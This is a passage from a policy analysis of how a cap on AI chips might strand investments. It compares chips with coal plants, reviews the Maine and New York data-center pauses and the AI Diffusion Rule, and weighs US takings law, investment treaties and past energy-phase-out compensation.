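Coal plants have historically run for about 50 years, according to *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals*. Technology companies usually spread the cost of a server over five or six years. A government that wants to reduce the number of running chips could let old ones wear out instead of ordering owners to switch them off. Suppose chips last five years, coal plants last 50, and each group has an even mix of ages. In two years, 40 percent of the chips would wear out but only 4 percent of the coal plants.

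The stock of AI chips is weighted toward newer ones, because companies have been buying more every year. If purchases doubled each year, more than three quarters of the chips would be less than two years old, and only about 10 percent would wear out in the next two years. Rapid construction has also kept China's coal plants young. In 2018, they were about 11 years old on average, compared with about 40 in the United States, so China had far more future emissions locked in.

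Waiting is also riskier with AI. An essay in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, describes AI as "like climate change on steroids" because the worst climate risks lie decades away, while some experts expect an AI catastrophe within several years. Better algorithms would also let the remaining chips do more as others wore out.

The buildings and power connections are more like a coal plant because they should outlast several generations of chips. A rule that lets owners use the first generation until it wears out, but not replace it, still strands much of the value of the buildings and connections.

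### AI ownership is more concentrated

Semieniuk and colleagues attribute 93 percent of the losses in oil and gas to 1,759 companies. By contrast, nine cloud companies expected to spend a combined total of almost $1 trillion in 2026. A group that small can easily coordinate its lobbying, as von Dulong fears, but a government can also negotiate more easily with nine companies than with more than a thousand.

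Millions of pension savers ultimately own part of the oil and AI industries, and may not know it. Governments are less directly exposed to AI than to oil, at least in the United States, where private companies own most of the chips. A president who agreed to a cap on chips would not have to write off a state-owned chip company, whereas some governments would have to write off a national oil company if they agreed to limit oil.

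The other owners Colgan and his coauthors describe have property that climate change threatens, such as beaches and farms, which gives them a special reason to support climate policy. A similar group is harder to find in AI. Some AI risks threaten particular businesses, such as banks that hackers might attack with AI. But if superintelligence could kill everyone, no group of owners would have much more to lose than any other, so nobody would have a special reason to pay for a campaign.

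### Fewer substitutes, and opposite effects on prices

A utility that closes a coal plant can build solar panels and still sell electricity. Solar manufacturers and landowners profit from the change and can lobby for it. A company that switches off its AI chips has no similar replacement, although better algorithms can do more with the chips still running. A limit on certain uses is less severe, because the same chips can do other work.

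The closest equivalents to the landowners in Kalkuhl and colleagues' model may be those who already own grid connections, chip factories and sites suitable for data centers. Most of them would earn less under a cap, so they would probably lobby against it. If the model applied to AI, their influence would push governments toward no cap at all.

Owners of running chips are an exception. A carbon tax lowers the value of existing coal mines by reducing demand for coal, whereas a chip cap can raise the rent on chips that are still allowed to run. *The Risk of Policy Tipping and Stranded Carbon Assets* (2019) finds that abandoning climate plans immediately raises the scarcity rent and market value of fossil-fuel companies. Abandoning a binding chip cap would instead lower the scarcity rent on existing chips. Owners with many running chips and few on order might therefore defend a cap once it was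 in force, while coal companies have no comparable reason to defend a carbon tax. The largest AI companies have both running chips and enormous orders, so their interests would depend on where the cap was set.

This difference also changes which countries gain. Mercure and colleagues expect fuel importers to benefit from climate policy, partly because they buy less fuel from abroad. Countries that rent AI computing from abroad would have to pay more for it under a cap, so they could not count on the savings that help make climate policy attractive to China and the European Union.

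Another difference is that refusing to take part can hurt a country under climate policy but would benefit it under a chip cap, unless the members also controlled exports. In the model of Mercure and colleagues, the United States cannot save its oil industry by rejecting climate policy, because falling demand elsewhere lowers the price of its oil. It ends up worse off than if it had joined the transition. A country that stayed outside a chip cap could buy the chips that members were not allowed to run and sell computing at the higher price.

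### What carries over

The case for regulating new equipment first is at least as strong for AI as for coal. *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals* estimates that canceling coal projects before construction could roughly close the gap between the coal industry's expected 2030 emissions and countries' pledges for that year. Canceling AI projects early is also cheap. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt campus, the owner lost 2 percent of the project's cost if the cap arrived before construction and 83 percent if it arrived after the chips.

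Early notice can help too, but only if investors believe it. *Challenges and opportunities of the full phase-out of fossil fuels* compares two models of a complete end to fossil-fuel use. In one, an earlier deadline strands more coal plants by mid-century. In the other, which assumes that companies foresee the future perfectly, a 2050 deadline strands fewer coal plants than a plan that meets the 1.5°C goal without a complete phase-out. Companies that know the deadline can avoid building plants they would have to close. If AI companies expected a government to abandon its cap, early notice might do little to slow their construction.

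Local benefits may be as politically important for data centers as they have been for coal and oil. The essay in Resources observes that coal and oil communities generally support the industries despite the pollution, because they bring high wages, payments to landowners and money for schools. It recommends that AI developers hire locally and avoid large tax breaks, so that towns have more reason to welcome them. A town would get a better deal from a developer that followed this advice, but it would also have more to lose from a cap on AI chips.

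## How have builders and governments responded to limits on data centers and chips?

The closest precedents for a cap on AI chips are limits on new data centers and on chip exports. Three of these came while companies already had projects under way. In January 2025, the US government limited how many AI chips most countries could buy, then dropped the limits four months later. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a pause on large data centers, which the governor vetoed because of a single project. New York's governor ordered a milder pause in July.

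### Maine's veto

A Maine bill, LD 307, would have stopped state and local authorities from issuing permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027. Twenty megawatts can run roughly 14,000 H100s, since each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. During the pause, a new council would have studied how data centers affect electricity bills, the grid and the environment.

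According to the Sun Journal, the bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, said its wording would allow one large project to continue at the former Loring Air Force Base. But this exemption was out of date within a few weeks. While lawmakers were debating the ban, developers proposed more data centers, including one in Sanford and another at a closed paper mill in Jay. Both developers said that even a temporary ban would effectively kill their projects.

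The Jay developer, JGT2 Redevelopment, had already bought the mill in December 2023, demolished about 425,000 square feet of unusable buildings and worked with regulators to clean up the site, according to the Sun Journal's *Developer of data center for Jay mill seeks exemption to proposed legislation* (2026). It planned a $550 million data center that Sentinel Data Centers would operate. JGT2 asked lawmakers for an exemption, but both chambers rejected an amendment that would have created a process for granting exemptions, according to News From The States' *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature*.

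Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. In her veto letter, published by the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026), she called a moratorium "appropriate" and wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay. She noted that the project there was under contract and had received several permits. She expected it to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and to bring in substantial property tax. When the mill closed in 2023, it accounted for about 22 percent of the town's tax base.

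The bill had passed by 79 votes to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so its supporters needed the governor's signature. The House's attempt to override the veto on 29 April failed, with 72 votes in favor and 65 against when 92 were required, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). By refusing to exempt one project, the bill's supporters lost a pause that would have covered almost every other large data center in the state.

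### How much was at stake in Jay?

Most of the $550 million was money companies planned to spend. JGT2 had paid for the land, demolition and cleanup, and some of that work would have been useful to any other industrial tenant. The signed contract and permits made the project look more certain than an ordinary proposal, but Mills's letter was mostly about what Jay would gain in the future.

The developer also helped organize the local support that Mills cited. *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’* (O'Connor, 2026) describes emails showing that the developer solicited letters from the area to give her "cover" for the veto. The company had little money at stake by the AI industry's standards, but it could make its case through a town that had lost its largest employer. The town's governing board, county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce also supported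 the project. The Maine State Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*.

The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle* reports that JGT2's Tony McDonald had told the town that "the moratorium would kill this project". He planned to hand over the building by the end of 2026 so that Sentinel could develop the site in 2027 and open early in 2028. The moratorium on permits would have ended about 16 months after the planned groundbreaking in July 2026. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, an 18-month delay reduces a data center's life-cycle value by about 9 percent, which a rich company could survive. But a small developer that depends on one operator could lose the whole project if the operator refused to wait, so McDonald's warning was plausible.

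New England News Collaborative's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Maine paper mill* (2026) reports that the operator, Sentinel, still withdrew about seven weeks after the veto, telling JGT2 that it did not intend to move forward "at this point". Maine Morning Star's *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out* (2026) quotes Sachs as saying the promised benefits had seemed "overstated at best". A government deciding which projects to exempt from a chip cap would also have difficulty judging which ones will go ahead, because even a signed contract doesn't guarantee it and developers have an incentive to sound confident.

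JGT2 has since revived the project, filing new permit applications in November (Valigra, 2026, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*). The next day, Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said that Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). JGT2 planned an open house for 10 December to answer residents' questions.

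Maine continued trying to restrict data centers after the veto. On the day of the veto, Mills signed another bill that excludes them from the state's business tax incentives. Sanford paused data-center development for 91 days, and officials in Westbrook and Brunswick considered doing the same (Mainebiz, *Maine data center council powers up for first meeting*). Mills also created an advisory council by executive order, with a final report due on 29 January 2027. The council's draft recommends thorough protections (Budion, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*). Its proposed rules would remove several incentives that developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*).

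### New York's pause

On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an executive order telling the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The order does not affect applications that the agency had already found complete, or permits from local governments. Hochul avoided a fight over a single project by exempting all data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

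The legislature had passed a broader bill in June. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the bill classifies data centers of 20 megawatts or more as large and applies some rules to much smaller ones. It exempts projects that start construction before it takes effect. The governor's order has no such exemption, since its coverage depends only on the status of a project's permit paperwork.

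The table applies both rules to three hypothetical 100-megawatt projects that need a state environmental permit.

| Project on the cutoff date | Governor's order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Application complete, construction not started | Review continues | Not exempt |
| Construction started, another application incomplete | Review of that application stops | Exempt |
| Application incomplete, construction not started | Review stops | Not exempt |

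A project already under construction has usually spent the most money. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt campus, stopping once the shell was built cost the owner five times as much as stopping before construction. An exemption based on paperwork can therefore exempt a developer that would lose little and stop one that would lose a lot. An exemption based on construction matches developers' spending more closely, but it gives them a reason to break ground before the deadline. Hochul's cutoff was the date of the order, so developers who learned of it that day had no time to complete an application.

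The order left the length of the pause uncertain. Hochul's press release, in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, describes a pause of up to one year. But according to *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the order lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes an environmental study, and it sets no deadline for that study. A lender would have to consider that the wait could be much longer. The firm also says the rights of developers who have already invested heavily are among the order's unsettled legal questions.

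It is hard to tell how much investment the order stopped. By May 2026, data centers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to New York's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, building all of it would cost about $456 billion. The trade publication Bisnow put the halted development at $10 billion in *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). The two figures may count different costs and projects, and developers often request connections for sites they may never build. A country that based its chip allowance on such requests would exempt a lot of capacity that nobody had paid for.

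The Department of Public Service must hold a technical conference by the end of 2026 and publish proposals for connecting large users by 12 February 2027. The order also tells the department to consider making data centers pay in advance and contribute to an insurance pool, which would protect other customers from the cost of stranded power lines. Hochul plans to seek the repeal of sales-tax exemptions for very large data centers in the 2027 legislative session.

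Ireland's experience suggests that data centers can still grow substantially under a limit that exempts existing commitments. From late 2021, the Irish grid operator effectively stopped offering new connections to data centers around Dublin, but it honored existing contracts. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, data centers' share of the country's metered electricity use rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, partly because companies were filling capacity they had reserved before the pause.

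### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to a cap on chips. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, to keep advanced chips away from China while letting allies buy them. The United States and 18 allies could get as many chips as they wanted. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could get almost none. Most countries, including Malaysia, India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced limits on how many they could get.

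| How chips could reach a country in the middle group | Approximate limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 H100-equivalents per buyer per year |
| General allowance | 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025–2027 |
| Approved company serving one country | 320,000 H100-equivalents per company in that country by the end of 2027 |
| Approved global cloud company from the US or an ally | 7 percent of the company's AI computing power in any one such country |

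A country could double its general allowance to 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Global cloud companies also had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries. The rule counted sales from 2025 onward, so it limited purchases rather than total holdings.

Malaysia seemed to be among the countries with the most to lose. Developers in the state of Johor, next to Singapore, had built or planned well over a gigawatt of data centers, many of them in the hope of attracting AI customers. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, Malaysia's general allowance would have filled only about 70 megawatts. The capacity at risk was smaller than the gap between those figures, because approved companies had much larger limits. For example, a cloud company with 2 million H100-equivalents worldwide could have put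 140,000 of them in Malaysia, enough to fill almost 200 megawatts.

Whether a Malaysian data center would stand empty under the rule depended on who planned to rent it. A large American cloud company could probably get approval. A company headquartered in China could not, and a smaller cloud company might find the security requirements too expensive. Landlords could also rent space for ordinary servers, though perhaps at a lower price. The government withdrew the rule before companies had to comply with most of it, so the number of buildings it would have stranded is unknown.

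American companies were among the loudest critics of the rule. Nvidia called it an overreach that would weaken American leadership. Oracle, which was expanding its data centers abroad, warned that the rule would hand much of the world's market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft asked the Trump administration to remove the quantity limits on friendly countries, arguing that those countries would otherwise turn to China. The European Commission objected because the rule put some EU members in the middle group and others among the favored allies. Anthropic, which buys computing but does not sell chips, supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened.

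On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class, but it did not emphasize stranded data centers.

The timing also suggests that future sales mattered more than past spending. Donald Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and American and Emirati officials announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would hold about 3.6 million H100s, roughly 70 times the UAE's general allowance. The rule could not have stranded a campus that did not yet exist, but it was an obstacle to one of the largest chip deals ever proposed.

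### A national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in 2026 that would pause data-center construction nationwide. A construction pause can harm unfinished projects more than New York's pause on permits, which would let a company with all its permits finish a half-built data center. Under a national pause, the company would have to stop work unless the law exempted buildings already under construction. It might also have to pay for chips it had nowhere to install.

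Sanders's reasons for a pause overlap with those for a chip cap. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that he cites AI's effects on the economy, privacy and children's mental health, as well as "existential threats". Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also endorsed a national moratorium. But by July, most Democrats in Congress had not endorsed one, and one of them, Josh Gottheimer, said that a blanket pause would "hand AI over to China". Most Republicans preferred the voluntary pledges that technology companies signed in March, in which the companies promised to build, bring or buy their own electricity supply.

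Restrictions have spread faster in state and local politics. Lawmakers in 15 states introduced data-center moratorium bills in 2026, and dozens of towns and counties, both Republican and Democratic, passed their own moratoriums. Only Maine's and New York's bills had reached a governor by mid-July, and neither governor had signed.

### Voters, campaign money and company leaders

Data centers can be unpopular even in towns that need the money. In a 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap, only 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome one nearby, and Long and Webb report growing public skepticism toward AI since then. Festus, Missouri, a former lead-mining center, had lost its main industry, like Jay, but its voters removed all four city council members who had approved a data center about 11 times as large as Jay's. Jay's voters, by contrast, reelected two members of the town's governing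 board the day before the legislature upheld the veto.

National campaign donors have mostly focused on AI regulation in general. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These donors had far more to gain or lose from the industry's future than from any one half-built data center, so their spending is weak evidence about the political influence of stranded assets.

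Some company leaders have said they would prefer slower AI progress. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a somewhat slower pace might be better for the world but would require coordination. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that more time would help. He said competition with China made it hard to slow down, and argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the leading American companies could work out the rest among themselves.

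Alphabet, which owns Hassabis's employer, had more than $900 billion of purchase commitments by September. That evidently did not stop him from speaking in favor of a slowdown. But until governments propose an actual limit, a company gives up nothing by favoring a slower pace on the condition that everyone else slows down too. Neither man offered to leave unused any chips his company had already ordered.

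### Sunk money or future business?

One test for separating these motives is whether an objection would disappear if the government exempted every project already under way. Mills's would have, because she wanted an exemption for one project and supported the rest of the bill. But she was defending jobs and tax revenue that Jay did not yet have. Committed spending mattered because it made those benefits seem close and gave a particular town something to lose.

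In New York, the industry kept objecting even though the order spared many of the most advanced applications. Business groups argued that the pause could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Long and Webb that the industry's real worry was the precedent, since developers now had to assume that a pause could happen anywhere. Exempting unfinished projects would not satisfy a company worried about its future ones.

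Sunk costs do not explain Nvidia's objection to the Diffusion Rule. Exempting every data center already under construction in Malaysia would have helped the landlords there, but Nvidia would still have faced limits on later sales. Governments in the rule's middle group also objected to being ranked below their neighbors, a complaint unrelated to sunk costs.

Rivalry with China was the most common argument against national limits. Exemptions cannot address it either, but a treaty that bound China might. Gottheimer was objecting to a pause by the United States alone, and Oracle feared that Chinese companies would take the customers it had to turn away. Both arguments would be much weaker if China accepted similar limits and inspectors could verify them.

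### How far do the cases apply to a chip cap?

None of the three limits would have switched off a running chip, so they provide no direct evidence of how owners would react to a cap below what is already installed. The Jay project's planned $550 million is also only about 0.02 percent of the roughly $2.3 trillion in purchase and lease commitments that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have reported.

Builders could also avoid these limits more easily than a worldwide cap. A developer that New York rejects can try Ohio, and an American cloud company that could not expand in Malaysia could have built in Japan. Companies might fight a worldwide cap harder because they would have nowhere else to go. But it would also restrict their competitors, whereas a state pause gives competitors elsewhere an advantage.

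The outcomes may not have depended on resistance from builders. A different governor might have signed Maine's bill, and the Trump administration might have withdrawn the Biden rule even if no company had opposed it. Companies' public statements are also weak evidence of their motives, because a company that mainly fears for its profits has good reason to talk about jobs or China instead.

These cases also became visible because someone proposed a limit and others fought it. A governor who expects to lose such a fight may never propose a limit, and a negotiator may quietly choose a higher cap to avoid the fight. Commitments could have their greatest effect in this way, leaving no veto or withdrawn rule to study.

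## Would governments owe compensation, and how have they paid it before?

A government could try to overcome resistance to a cap on AI chips by paying the companies that lose money. It might also be legally required to pay them. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and a treaty would not remove that duty. But American courts usually hold that a rule restricting the use of property does not "take" it, even when the owner loses a lot of money. The United States could therefore probably order companies to switch off AI chips without paying for most of them, though governments have often paid in similar situations anyway.

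### Restrictions on land and buildings

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978). Penn Central owned Grand Central Terminal, a Manhattan railroad station that the city had made a protected landmark in 1967. A few months later, Penn Central leased the space above the station to a developer, who promised to pay at least $3 million a year once an office tower was built there. The city's landmarks commission rejected plans for towers of 55 and 53 stories, and Penn Central sued.

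The Court ruled for the city. It said it had no set formula for such cases, but it weighed how much the owner had lost, how far the rule upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government had taken. A physical invasion is more likely to count as a taking than a program that spreads costs and benefits across the economy. Penn Central could still run the station at a reasonable return and transfer its unused building rights to other properties nearby.

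The Court also compared the loss with the value of the whole property, not just the airspace. That choice could decide a case about AI chips. If a campus worth $40 billion had to switch off a quarter of its chips and its value fell to $32 billion, the idle chips would have lost nearly all their value, but the campus would have lost only 20 percent. The Court has allowed far larger losses. In 1915, it let Los Angeles shut down a brickyard although the owner said his land would fall in value from about $800,000 to $60,000.

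Penn Central signed its lease after the city had protected the station. The Court did not base its decision on the timing, but a company that orders chips while governments are negotiating a cap would also find it hard to claim that the cap was a surprise.

A temporary cap might be harder to challenge. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) concerned a planning agency that stopped almost all construction on the most sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a long-term plan. Owners of about 400 vacant lots argued that any ban on all use of their land, however short, was automatically a taking. The Court disagreed, partly because such a rule would make governments pay for ordinary permit delays, and held that whether a pause requires compensation depends on the circumstances.

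That reasoning suits land better than chips. People around the lake typically waited 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, and the land was still there when the ban ended. A chip that lasts five years would lose more than half its working life in 32 months. The owner of a half-built data center would be more like the lot owners, but would probably be paying interest on a large loan during the wait.

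### Restrictions on movable goods

Chips are movable property, which the U.S. Supreme Court protects less from regulation than land. A rule that makes land worthless is normally a taking, but the Court has said that owners of movable property should expect that a new regulation might make it worthless.

In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government could ban the sale of artifacts made with feathers from eagles and other birds without compensating the traders who owned them, even if the birds had been killed before the law protected them. The Court found no taking because the traders could still keep the artifacts, give them away or charge people to see them. It called the loss of future profits a "slender reed" for a claim, and warned that paying for every such loss would force the government to "regulate by purchase". It also cited cases from around the time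 of Prohibition, in which the government paid nothing to owners of legally acquired alcohol that they could no longer sell for drinking.

The U.S. government does owe compensation if it takes the goods for itself. A federal program to stabilize raisin prices required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year and 30 percent in the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them more than $680,000. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the program took the raisins, so the government had to pay for them. The Court acknowledged that a limit on production might have cost growers just as much, but it treats such a limit as regulation.

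A law that made companies surrender 30 percent of their chips would therefore require payment, while one that made them switch off 30 percent probably would not. The plans from MIRI and the AI Futures Project are harder to classify because they would move chips into monitored sites. A court might treat the move as only regulation if the owners kept the chips and the income from them, but the case would look more like *Horne* if a government agency took possession.

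When the government must pay, it normally owes the market value at the time of the taking, not what the owner spent. If it seized chips during a slump, it might owe very little.

### Orders that never arrive

Companies with chips on order have the weakest claim. In 1917, Omnia Commercial Company held a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company below the market price. Before the first delivery, the US government requisitioned the mill's entire output for 1918 and ordered Allegheny not to fulfill the contract. Omnia put its loss at $990,000. In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the contract was property but held that the government had ended it rather than taken it. The government owed the mill for the steel but owed Omnia nothing. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the government would have had to pay for an "appalling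 number" of contracts that the war had made impossible to perform.

If a cap stopped chip deliveries, Alphabet and Meta would be in much the same position as Omnia, with far more money at stake.

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result a year later in *Brooks-Scanlon*. The government had taken a half-built ship, the materials and the benefit of the buyer's earlier payments. It had to pay because it had effectively put itself in the buyer's place. A government that took over a company's chip order to supply its own laboratories would probably owe compensation for the same reason.

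The table applies these cases to a cap. No court has ruled on one, so the entries are predictions.

| Property | If the government forbids its use or delivery | If the government takes it over |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Probably nothing, though a sudden and total loss could make a strong case | Market value |
| Undelivered orders | Nothing | Value of the buyer's contract |
| Half-built sites | Probably nothing for a short pause; uncertain for a long one | Market value |

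### How contracts divide the loss

If the government does not pay, the companies' contracts largely determine who bears the loss. A force majeure clause excuses a company that cannot meet its obligations because of an event outside its control, such as a war or a new law, but it rarely excuses payment. A change-of-law clause specifies who pays when a new law raises costs, and may let one side renegotiate or end the contract.

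Suppose a company has ordered $10 billion of servers that a cap allows it to receive but not to run. A force majeure clause probably would not excuse the company from paying the full price. If the contract also has a change-of-law clause that lets the company cancel for 20 percent of the price, the company pays $2 billion and the supplier loses the rest of the sale.

Where a contract has no such clause, courts apply general rules, which tend to favor sellers. In *Omnia*, the Supreme Court cited a 1915 English case in which the government had requisitioned wheat that its owners had sold but not yet delivered. The buyer sued the sellers and lost. American law also generally excuses sellers who cannot deliver because of a government order.

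During Prohibition, American courts often released tenants from leases that allowed only a saloon, but they were much less willing to do so if the lease allowed other lawful businesses. By the same logic, a lease that allowed only AI computing might end under a cap on AI chips, while one that allowed any kind of data center would continue.

Courts are also less willing to excuse a company from a risk it could have foreseen. As governments discuss a cap more openly, companies will have more reason to mention it in their contracts. While chips are scarce, suppliers can probably insist that buyers take on the risk of a cap.

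### Claims by foreign investors

Foreign owners may have another route to compensation. Governments have signed more than 2,500 investment treaties, which let investors from one country bring claims against another country's government before independent arbitrators. An American company cannot use these treaties against the United States, but a foreign fund that owned part of an American data center might be able to if its home country had a suitable treaty with the United States. China has no such treaty with the United States.

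Law firms that advise investors write much of the material on how these treaties apply to AI data centers. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, labeled "attorney advertising", urges investors to arrange treaty protection before a dispute becomes foreseeable. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026) put more emphasis on governments' defenses in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law published their report jointly with Cooley, the law firm where two of the three work. Both firms could earn fees from the disputes they predict.

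The claim that best fits a cap is indirect expropriation, in which the investor remains the legal owner but loses most of the investment's use or value. According to Lightfoot and colleagues, arbitrators look for a substantial and lasting loss. A week-long ban might be too short. They may also consider whether the measure was proportionate to its purpose and what the investor could reasonably have expected. A state that acts in good faith and without discrimination to protect lives or national security may owe nothing, even if investors lose heavily. Many treaties also contain security exceptions, some of which let the state decide for itself whether they apply.

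A cap that applied equally to domestic and foreign owners and aimed to prevent a catastrophe would fit these defenses well. A government that made foreign-owned data centers switch off first would be much more exposed to compensation claims.

Investors can also claim that a state treated them unfairly, even if it did not expropriate them. The Canadian province of Ontario had a contract to buy electricity from Windstream, an American company that planned an offshore wind farm. Ontario then suspended all offshore wind development, citing scientific uncertainty. Quinn Emanuel reports that arbitrators ordered Canada to pay C$25.2 million because Ontario had done little to resolve the uncertainty and had left the project's future undecided. A government that paused chip installations because the risks of AI were uncertain would be better able to defend itself against such a claim if it paid for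 research on them.

Governments are also more likely to owe compensation when they have made promises to particular investors. Spain guaranteed subsidized prices for renewable electricity, then cut them after the 2008 financial crisis. Investors have brought more than fifty claims against it, totaling over $10 billion. Those who had relied only on a general law were more likely to lose than those who had a promise about their own plant. A data-center owner with a signed tax agreement or a permit for a named site would therefore have a better claim than one that had only expected friendly policies.

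Even a successful claim may not cover lost profits. After protests, Peru revoked the Canadian company Bear Creek's authorization for a silver mine, and arbitrators found that this was indirect expropriation. Bear Creek asked for more than $500 million, mostly for the value of the future mine. The arbitrators awarded about $18 million, based on what the company had spent.

Countries that joined a cap could agree in the same treaty that the cap gave their investors no right to compensation, but investors from other countries could still sue.

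### What governments have paid

The precedents below come from energy policy, where governments have closed or devalued expensive equipment before it wore out.

| Policy | Payment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| German nuclear phase-out | €2.428 billion | Electricity the companies could no longer produce, and wasted investment |
| German lignite phase-out | Up to €4.35 billion | Lost profits and extra costs, by negotiation |
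| German hard-coal closures, first auction | €317 million | Owners' bids |
| Dutch ban on coal power from 2030 | Nothing for the newest plants | About ten years' notice |
| US electricity deregulation, Order 888 | Different for each departing customer | Lost revenue minus the market value of the power |

In 2002, Germany gave each nuclear plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce. It increased these allowances in late 2010, but reversed the increase after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011 and set closing dates for the plants. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the government could close the plants but had to compensate companies for electricity from the 2002 allowances that they could no longer produce, and for investments they had made in reliance on the increase before it was reversed. The government did not have to pay for the profits they would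 have earned from the increase.

*Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*, from World Nuclear News, reports that a 2018 German law offered up to €1 billion, but the court found it inadequate in 2020. The government settled in 2021. Clean Energy Wire reports that Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million. About €2.3 billion of the total was for unused electricity, at roughly €33 per megawatt-hour. A government could similarly pay chip owners a fixed sum for each hour of permitted operation that a cap took away.

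In return, the companies agreed to drop all their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's treaty claim, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. Vattenfall had asked for €4.3 billion and settled for about a third of that.

Germany negotiated payments of up to €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG for closing their lignite (brown coal) plants. The European Commission, which must approve large subsidies, questioned whether Germany should pay for profits so far in the future. It approved RWE's payment in 2023. LEAG later accepted a deal that would pay it about €1.2 billion for costs such as restoring mines and supporting workers, and the rest only if its plants would have remained profitable without the phase-out. A similar condition would stop AI companies from collecting compensation for data centers that were already failing.

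Germany closed many of its hard-coal plants through auctions, in which owners bid the amount they would accept to shut down. In the first auction, in 2020, the government paid an average of about €66,000 per megawatt, well below the maximum of €165,000. One winner was Vattenfall's Moorburg plant, which had cost about €3 billion and opened only five years earlier. Even at the maximum price, Vattenfall would have received only €264 million for the plant's 1,600 megawatts. Many plants were losing money, and owners knew that the maximum price would fall in later rounds and that the government could eventually close plants without paying.

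An auction to retire AI chips might cost more than one to retire coal plants. Each chip removed under a cap would raise the rent that the remaining chips could earn, so their owners would demand more to switch them off. Closing a coal plant does little to raise the value of the others when governments are also promoting wind and solar power.

The Netherlands passed its coal ban in 2019. It paid Vattenfall €52.5 million for an old plant in Amsterdam that had to close almost immediately. It offered nothing to RWE and Uniper, whose new plants had opened in 2015 and 2016, because they had until 2030 to earn money or switch to another fuel. Both companies filed treaty claims, and RWE asked for about €1.4 billion. In 2022, a court in The Hague rejected their separate claims under domestic law because they could have foreseen limits on coal and had enough time to adapt. Both later dropped their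 treaty claims, Uniper as a condition of a rescue by the German government and RWE after German courts had ruled against this kind of arbitration within the European Union. Chip owners would need much less than ten years' notice to recover the cost of their chips, but they might need longer to recover the cost of their buildings.

American electricity deregulation offers the most explicit formula. In 1996, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 888, which opened utilities' power lines to their competitors. Some utilities had built plants for wholesale customers who could now leave. FERC let them charge those customers an exit fee:

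Stranded cost = (expected yearly revenue from the customer − yearly market value of the power) × years the utility could reasonably have expected to keep the customer

If a customer paid $50 million a year for power that the utility could sell elsewhere for $35 million, and the utility could have expected to keep the customer for six more years, the fee was $90 million. The formula applied only to contracts signed by 11 July 1994, when FERC published its first proposal on stranded costs. FERC expected utilities to protect themselves after that by writing exit fees into their contracts.

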